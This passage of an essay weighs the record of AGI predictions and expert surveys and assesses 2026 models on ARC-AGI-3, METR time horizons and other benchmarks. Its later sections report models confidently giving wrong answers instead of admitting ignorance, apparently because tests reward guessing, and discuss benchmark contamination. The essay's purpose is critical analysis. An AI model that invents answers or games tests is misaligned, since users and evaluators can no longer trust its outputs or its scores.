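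Loss does not measure general intelligence. It adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each word. Suppose that in a 100-word passage of computer code, 99 words are routine and the last depends on solving a difficult problem. If the probability of each routine word rises from 90% to 91%, the total loss falls by 99 × ln(0.91/0.90), or about 1.09. If instead the probability of the difficult word rises from 10% to 30%, the loss falls by ln 3, or about 1.10. The loss falls by almost the same amount whether the model gets slightly better at punctuation and boilerplate or becomes three times as likely to solve the problem, so the only way to tell which has happened is to test the model on problems.

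## The record of past predictions and surveys of experts

Trend lines alone don't give a date for AGI, so anyone who predicts the year it will arrive is relying partly on judgement. People have made such predictions since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted years have passed to check how accurate that judgement was.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins with a collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction.

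Research on expert judgement gives reason to doubt forecasts of AGI. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone forecasting AGI is predicting a single event that has never happened, and may wait decades to learn the outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues studied five famous predictions in detail. For each, they looked for a falsifiable claim, identified its hidden assumptions, and asked how reasonable it would have seemed at the time. Some claims were hard to extract. Searle's Chinese Room argument, for example, puts no limit on what a computer can do, but its background intuitions suggest that the symbol-handling programs of 1980 were a dead end. Armstrong and colleagues count that as a correct prediction.

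### Dartmouth and the early optimists

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of the problems they listed, such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available. The organisers included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. Nobody had more experience of what computers could do, and the organisers had no reason to suspect that understanding English would be far harder for a computer than the mathematics it already did.

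Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions "very wrong". That seems a little harsh, since the proposal promised only an advance on at least one problem. The organisers were mainly wrong about the scale of the work. They also conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and language models have since become fluent without anyone producing such a description.

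Later forecasts were bolder. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several by leaders of the field:

- In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave a computer ten years to become world chess champion.
- In 1965 Simon gave machines twenty years to become capable of any work a man can do.
- In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.
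- In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

The archive lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often optimists are wrong. A missed date also doesn't show that a predicted achievement is impracticable. The computer chess champion that Simon and Newell predicted arrived 29 years late.

### Kurzweil and Vinge

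Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each worked through the list in a random order. One graded all 172 statements and the others graded at least ten each. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, since Kurzweil had obviously picked 2009 because ten years was a round number.

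Of the 531 grades that volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and 11% were unclassifiable. His success rate was therefore 42%, or 48% without the unclassifiable grades. A second group of volunteers, working under looser conditions, graded more harshly and marked 57% false or weakly false. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

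Armstrong and colleagues find Kurzweil's score of 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. They conclude that his trend model deserves more attention than his judgement, since he seems to learn little from his mistakes. Extending computing trends for ten years is a different skill from predicting when AGI will arrive, so I think the score is weak evidence about the reliability of his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* reports that he gave that date in the same 1999 book, and that many people then thought it preposterous.

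Vinge's forecast is harder to grade. The thirty years he gave in 1993 ended without anyone creating superhuman intelligence, but his more careful window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left.

### What sceptics predicted

Dreyfus, an outsider to AI research, predicted in 1965 that the field's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. AI researchers were confident at the time, but he was right. He also predicted that programs would struggle with ambiguity in language and with context. Armstrong and colleagues call this astoundingly prescient, and note that he was often right for the right reasons. But he also wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nobody at the time could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014 computers could beat everyone at chess and translate most passages understandably. Sensible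 people in 1965 would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus and been wrong, which makes it hard to know whom to trust now.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997, when it beat the world champion although it could only play chess. Much later, in a remark quoted on LessWrong, he doubted that the singularity would happen "in the next couple of centuries". That forecast can't be tested until about 2200, but in interviews in 2023 Hofstadter said that recent language models had shaken his beliefs and that machines might soon eclipse people. His change of mind suggests, but doesn't prove, that he had little basis for his estimate of two centuries.

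Predictions about mathematics are easier to check. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million reward (VentureBeat, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*). More than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, found with the company's AI, Claude. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus had called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

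Armstrong and colleagues used this same problem in 2014 to distinguish "grind" from "insight". One can estimate how long a job will take if it needs only hard work and resources, but not if it needs an idea that nobody has had. They asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would solve the Riemann hypothesis, and warned that if AGI was a problem of that kind, its arrival date would be just as uncertain. The researchers' error of almost thirty years supports their warning. The same uncertainty applies to confident predictions that AGI is a long way off because it needs new ideas.

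### Forecasts since 2024

Todd, who has argued that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, checked forecasts of AI progress against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political and economic events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models reached 94% in September.

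Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. Todd thinks that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, reports a worse record. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code that year. Five forecasts are too few to give a rate, and the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September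 2026, but Musk's and Hinton's forecasts weren't merely late.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate the two raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, AI would take over its own development between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, which deserves some suspicion after Kurzweil's self-grading, but they did find that progress was slower than they had predicted.

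Kokotajlo's dates have changed more than his scenario. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in January 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. In November his group published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. AGI and an intelligence explosion aren't quite the same event, but a reader who planned around either date would have had to revise those plans within the year.

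Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters who expected AGI by 2030 predicted 2025's benchmark results about as accurately as the others did. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

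### Surveys up to 2023

Ben Goertzel helped to run one of the first surveys of AGI specialists, at a 2009 AGI conference. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 attendees, who were asked when AI would reach milestones such as passing a Turing test and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. They disagreed strongly about the dates and the order, but most expected human-level AI within the coming decades. They also doubted that massive funding would have much effect, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Companies have since spent enormous sums on one approach and got general-purpose models, which counts strongly against that opinion, though it may yet prove right about AGI.

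*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". About 170 of the 550 people they invited replied, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2040.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. Others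 estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans, and gave it a 50% chance only by 2116.

### How wording moves the date

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the two dates should be almost the same, but they are 69 years apart. The instructions for the first question told the researchers to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so they had no reason to allow extra decades for employers to catch up. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon's or plumber's whole job, while "task" makes them picture something smaller. In any case, the researchers can't have been reporting a date they had already settled on.

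Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, puts the effect of such framing at ten to 15 years, with the definition unchanged. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single estimate of a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range describes the researchers' views much better than the single year 2047.

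### Whether current methods will suffice

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. According to Voss, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. People often cite this as evidence that experts don't expect AGI.

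A year later, other experts, on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The panel regularly polls scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports these results, from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that could do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

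A researcher can doubt that current methods will produce AGI and still expect it by 2100. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives current methods a 20% chance of success and thinks that if they fail, there is a 75% chance that somebody finds methods that work by 2100. The total chance of AGI is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. This researcher would agree with both the AAAI majority, who think current methods are unlikely to succeed, and the median LEAP expert. Goertzel similarly thinks AGI is practicable but needs more than a bigger language model.

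The AAAI answer is also hard to grade, because developers keep changing their methods. A system trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning and working as an agent might count as a scaled-up version of the 2025 approach or as something new, so a respondent who said "unlikely" could claim to have been right whatever happened.

Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, LEAP's median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100, these fall to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the even-odds date between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters gave a similar chance of AGI before 2100, and a median date of 2047 if it does arrive by then.

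The forecasters were also predicting when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2048 should answer 2048. This format avoids the need for a referee, but it has caused confusion. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario and corrected it after a critic objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

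None of these surveys included a question about whether AGI would come from work on limited AI or from people who set out to build it, so they are evidence about whether AGI is practicable but not about whether limited AI leads to it.

### Forecasting platforms in 2026

Anyone can forecast events on the website Metaculus and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020. To count as AGI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, demonstrate expert knowledge of many fields, and show robotic skill, such as assembling a model car from instructions. In December 2026, the estimate from about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030.

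The table below shows how the estimates have changed. The 2022 and 2023 figures for Metaculus come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| Source | Year of forecast | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus | 2022 | 2057 | 35 |
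| Metaculus | 2023 | 2031 | 8 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 2033 | 8 |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | 2030 | 3 |

More than a third of the 95 forecasts that Armstrong and colleagues examined put AI roughly twenty years away, in line with the old joke that it always is. In the table, however, the median predicted wait has shrunk by much more than the time that passed, as one would expect if forecasters were reacting to something real. They could also be reacting to one another. But the size of the jumps suggests that the forecasts are imprecise. The Metaculus median fell by about 26 years between 2022 and 2023, so it must have been far off in at least one of those years.

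The Metaculus date is about twenty years earlier than LEAP's, though both were given in 2026. Part of the gap must come from the definitions. Metaculus requires passing a fixed set of tests once, which is easier than LEAP's standard of outperforming strong professionals in every office job at a reasonable price, although LEAP doesn't require robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the Metaculus definition as poor. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in who takes part.

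Some forecasters don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will be able to grade this prediction. Benaich does grade his predictions, and scored the previous year's ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

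People who find a subject exciting are more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose 30% of researchers expect AGI soon, and they are twice as likely as the others to reply. They would make up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, of the replies. With a response rate of 15%, AI Impacts could easily miss a bias of that size. Its researchers found that most of the groups they compared replied at similar rates, which is reassuring about traits such as career stage, but they couldn't check the opinions of people who never answered.

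Surveying a select group makes the problem worse. People who attend an AGI conference mostly think AGI is worth working on. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covered 59 people in February 2026, makes the similar point that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders.

Money and reputation affect predictions on both sides. Chief executives raising billions and investors in AI companies have an obvious motive to predict AGI soon. Academics who work on other methods have a motive to say that scaling won't be enough, because funding and students follow the method that people expect to win. François Chollet has argued that the industry's focus on language models set AGI back by five to ten years. He may be right, but he isn't neutral, because he created a reasoning test meant to expose those models' weaknesses.

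A forecaster's interests are a reason to check their argument, but they don't show how far to adjust the date they predict. In Todd's comparison, the superforecasters had little at stake and the best general forecasting record, yet their predictions were less accurate than the chief executives'.

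## Tests of general ability in current systems

In September 2026 executives at two leading companies said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He was less definite elsewhere. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

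Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that Huang had already announced AGI once that year.

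Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus but agrees with Huang, because Astra meets a definition of AGI that Forrester published in 2025. But Forrester's first stage of AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is nearly a description of limited AI.

### What the proposed tests show about Astra

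The AGI Society, which runs the AGI conferences, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed and concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The proposals include Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test (a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee) and Nils Nilsson's employment test (a machine does the jobs that people are paid to do). Nobody had given Astra many of these tests. For the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

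Astra's scores varied widely across the tests it had been given. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools allowed) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Low scores like the last two are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison, since hardly anyone could answer most of Humanity's Last Exam.

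The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A stronger internal model had found the solution, and Astra had only put the proof into a form a computer could check.

Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage used for a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the release, he said that as far as he knew no AI had yet done any of the ten. Some are things ordinary people do, such as following the plot of a new film, but three require work good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A person or system that did only the other seven would fall one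 short of the threshold, so nearly everyone alive would fail the test. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence about unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to press the controls to find out what they do, work out how the game's world behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, which rely only on very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object.

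The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore scores players on whether they finish and how few actions they need.

Until the autumn, language models did very poorly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Its successor, Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

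That software is called a harness. It determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. In the foundation's standard harness, the model writes notes and keeps only what it has chosen to write down. OpenAI's harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results at every level of reasoning effort:

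| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run that scored 62.7%. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as much text and were more than three times as fast.

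### Whether the harness or the model earned the score

Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the gap is a reason to discount the higher figure. She is right that one widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used different harnesses. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

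Her headline goes too far, however. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter manages memory. It doesn't contain the rules of the games, so Astra still had to work those out. The adapter let Astra keep its train of thought from one move to the next, as the people who set the human baseline did naturally. Someone who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would probably play badly too, and we would call that a memory problem. It would be useful to know how Sol does with the same adapter. If it did nearly as well as Astra, most of the progress would have come from the harness after all.

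ARC Prize sets a stricter standard than OpenAI. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra fell well short of that standard in September.

The gap also bears on whether models need to learn continuously. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores memories by changing its internal connections or by writing in a scratchpad, and that scratchpads have gone surprisingly far. They have gone far, but Astra scored more than a third lower on ARC-AGI-3 with a scratchpad alone. Even the adapter preserves reasoning only during a run, and Forrester says "the learning dies with the run." A system could therefore get a near-perfect score here and still get zero for long-term memory storage, the ability on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points.

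Scores have risen since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter in results published on 4 December. The same results include a public contest for open-source systems that could run offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. On the older ARC-AGI-2, which consists of visual puzzles, the best entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

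The contest results are a reason for caution about what these tests measure. The entrants built their systems to win this contest, and nobody suggests that the winners are AGIs. Chess turned out not to require general intelligence, contrary to Hofstadter's guess, and ARC-AGI-2 may not require it either. A high score from Astra is more impressive than the same score from a contest entry, because Astra can also write software and prove theorems, but then those other abilities are the evidence for its generality.

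### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It then calculated the median number of actions for each level among the people who completed that level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

This surprised the test's designers, who had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra tended to work out the rules and then play about as efficiently as a person, whereas the designers had pictured an AI that won by trying everything. Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of the game as it played. One of its notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. In a third harness, which let it run code,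 Astra wrote separate programs for one maze game to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols.

Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". But he added that outsiders don't yet know how robust the ability is, and called that the key question.

The action count measures how much experience of a game a player needs, and by that measure Astra beat the typical person, but it leaves out most of what Astra used. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so the cost of the 99.9% run would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts. Astra had also learned from far more text than anybody could read. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to devour the entire Internet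 first. That is a fair objection if efficiency is part of the definition, but it doesn't affect whether such a system can do unfamiliar tasks, and a system could be an AGI even if it were expensive.

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games are small and, unlike most of life, each has a definite goal and rules under which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

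### Time horizons

Finishing a game takes a person minutes, while most jobs consist of tasks that take hours or weeks. The evaluator METR measures how far models have got with longer work. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each one takes. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

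Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the probability the model succeeds, and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h, the value of t at which p is one half, the model's time horizon.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. On its coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

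A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace someone for 27 hours. If b is 1, the same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. It would therefore be much less useful to an employer who needs near-certainty than to one who can check the result and try again.

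The people who set the times are also usually new to the task. An employee who already knows the project would need less time, so the horizon would be shorter if METR measured it against such employees. The horizon also gets harder to measure as models improve. Timing one person on a single 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and the tasks that are easiest to score automatically are not typical of long projects, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to do. METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it can measure that improvement less precisely.

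The horizon measures task length within one kind of work, which is its main limitation for the question of AGI. A model could go from one hour of programming to a thousand without getting any better at teaching a class. But longer tasks also involve more problems that nobody described at the start, so some of the increase in the horizon probably reflects better handling of the unexpected.

### Easy questions and wrong guesses

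*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, partly answers Marcus's question about robustness. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the five averaged 86%.

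Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. That seems right, though the drop to 86% is less dramatic than it may sound. A person who independently had a 97% chance of getting each attempt right would get five in a row right 86% of the time. People make slips too, so a fair comparison would have each person repeat the questions as the models did. The questions also came from the models' known weak points, so models should be more consistent on easy questions in general.

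Visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. This suggests that the models often fail to see what is in the picture, and more reasoning can't recover information they never took in. This gap in generality matters because people use their eyes for most of what they do, but it is specific enough that developers know what to work on.

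Another kind of unreliability appears when a model doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and counts how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. These are the rates it published in the autumn of 2026, as a share of the questions that each model failed to answer correctly:

| Model | Wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance |
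|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline to answer 16. At 4%, the second would answer one or two wrongly and decline the rest. Both give the same number of correct answers, but only the second can be left to work unsupervised on anything that matters.

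The spread from 4% to 59% is evidence against the view, often held by sceptics, that confident invention is a basic defect of language models, since all four are large models of the same general type and date from the same few months. How often a model guesses probably depends a good deal on what its developers reward. Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, so a pure guess on a question with four options earns a quarter of a point more, on average, than honestly leaving it blank.

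### Contaminated tests

Developers who aim for a high test score may end up with a model that is better at the test but worse to use. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. Contamination is a cruder problem. If the test questions and answers are on the Internet, a model may have seen them during training, and its score then partly reflects memory.

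SWE-bench Verified suffered from both. It consists of 500 real bug reports from public software projects, and a model has to change the code so that hidden checks pass. For more than a year companies cited it in nearly every announcement of a new model. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the test, published an audit and stopped using it. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and judged that 59.4% had serious faults. Many of the checks rejected code that worked, for instance because it didn't use a name that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI also found that, for some of the problems, leading models could reproduce the original programmers' fixes or other details they shouldn't have known.

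The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the test. If correct code always failed them, a model without information about the hidden checks could score at most about 84%. Scoring higher would require that information, so near the top of the scale a better score might be evidence of more contamination. The audit also means that earlier models were somewhat better than their scores suggested, because faulty problems caused some of their failures.

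Newer tests avoid some of this. ARC Prize reports top scores only on tasks that it hasn't published, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains for the earlier versions. One set is fully private. The set behind Astra's scores is only "semi-private", because testing a company's model means sending the games to the company's computers. Keeping the tasks unpublished guards fairly well against contamination but not against Goodhart's law, because the format has been public since March and a developer could train a model on thousands of home-made games of the same type. OpenAI had a motive to do well, since it put the 99.9% at the top of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It matters a great deal whether Astra was trained this way, because that would make the games less unfamiliar to it, but OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the model.

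The close variants in *Humanity's First Exam* also help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answer to the original question will tend to get the variant wrong. The questions safest from memorisation are those that nobody could answer when the model was trained. New Olympiad problems come close to this every summer, and open problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, meet the condition completely. But such problems test one subject, at a level far above what most people can do, so solving them is good evidence that a machine can produce something new but not that it can do everything a person can.

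### Unfamiliar material

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the kind of test that Landgrebe and Smith predicted machines would fail, except that it is not continually renewed. Astra, a general-purpose model, did better on it than the typical person. The broad claim that machines cannot handle unfamiliar material is therefore no longer tenable, even if Astra had practised on similar games, since people had also practised on other games.

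Landgrebe and Smith could reply that each game runs on a few fixed rules, which makes it a logic system in their terms, and that they never denied machines could master such systems. Their claim would then cover only open-ended situations, where the rules shift and nobody has defined success. Marcus similarly thinks Astra will do best where a computer can check the answer and will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Landgrebe and Smith's narrower claim is serious, and no game with a definite goal can test it. Results from research and robotics bear on it more directly.

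In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues mathematically that no test could establish generality once and for all. He defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources, and argues that the term has no definite meaning without these. He also argues that a system that qualifies as AGI under one distribution of tasks can fail to qualify under another, even if the two differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

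The first point is sound, and it also applies to people, most of whom would do badly on a distribution of ten-digit multiplications. The second is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks and a system manages exactly 95%. If examiners replace one task in a thousand, swapping tasks it passes for tasks it fails, the system no longer qualifies, but its average has fallen only to 94.9%. In general, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the average success rate by at most one percentage point.

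No such limit applies if they change every task a little, for instance by rewording each question. A system could in principle go from nearly perfect to useless. *Humanity's First Exam* provides some evidence on whether this happens. Close variants and repeated tries together lowered the best models' scores from about 97% to 86%, a noticeable loss but far from a collapse.

Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The reasoning is related to the proof that no program solves the halting problem. Examiners rarely have an infallible method for anything. A driving examiner watches someone for half an hour, infers how they will drive for years, and is sometimes wrong. The inference is less reliable with AI, because a person who can park and merge safely can nearly always recognise a stop sign in the rain, whereas a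 model that proves new theorems may still misread a simple picture. An examiner therefore has to test a much wider range of abilities in a model than in a person before drawing conclusions about the untested ones.

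## What happened as assistance tools came into use

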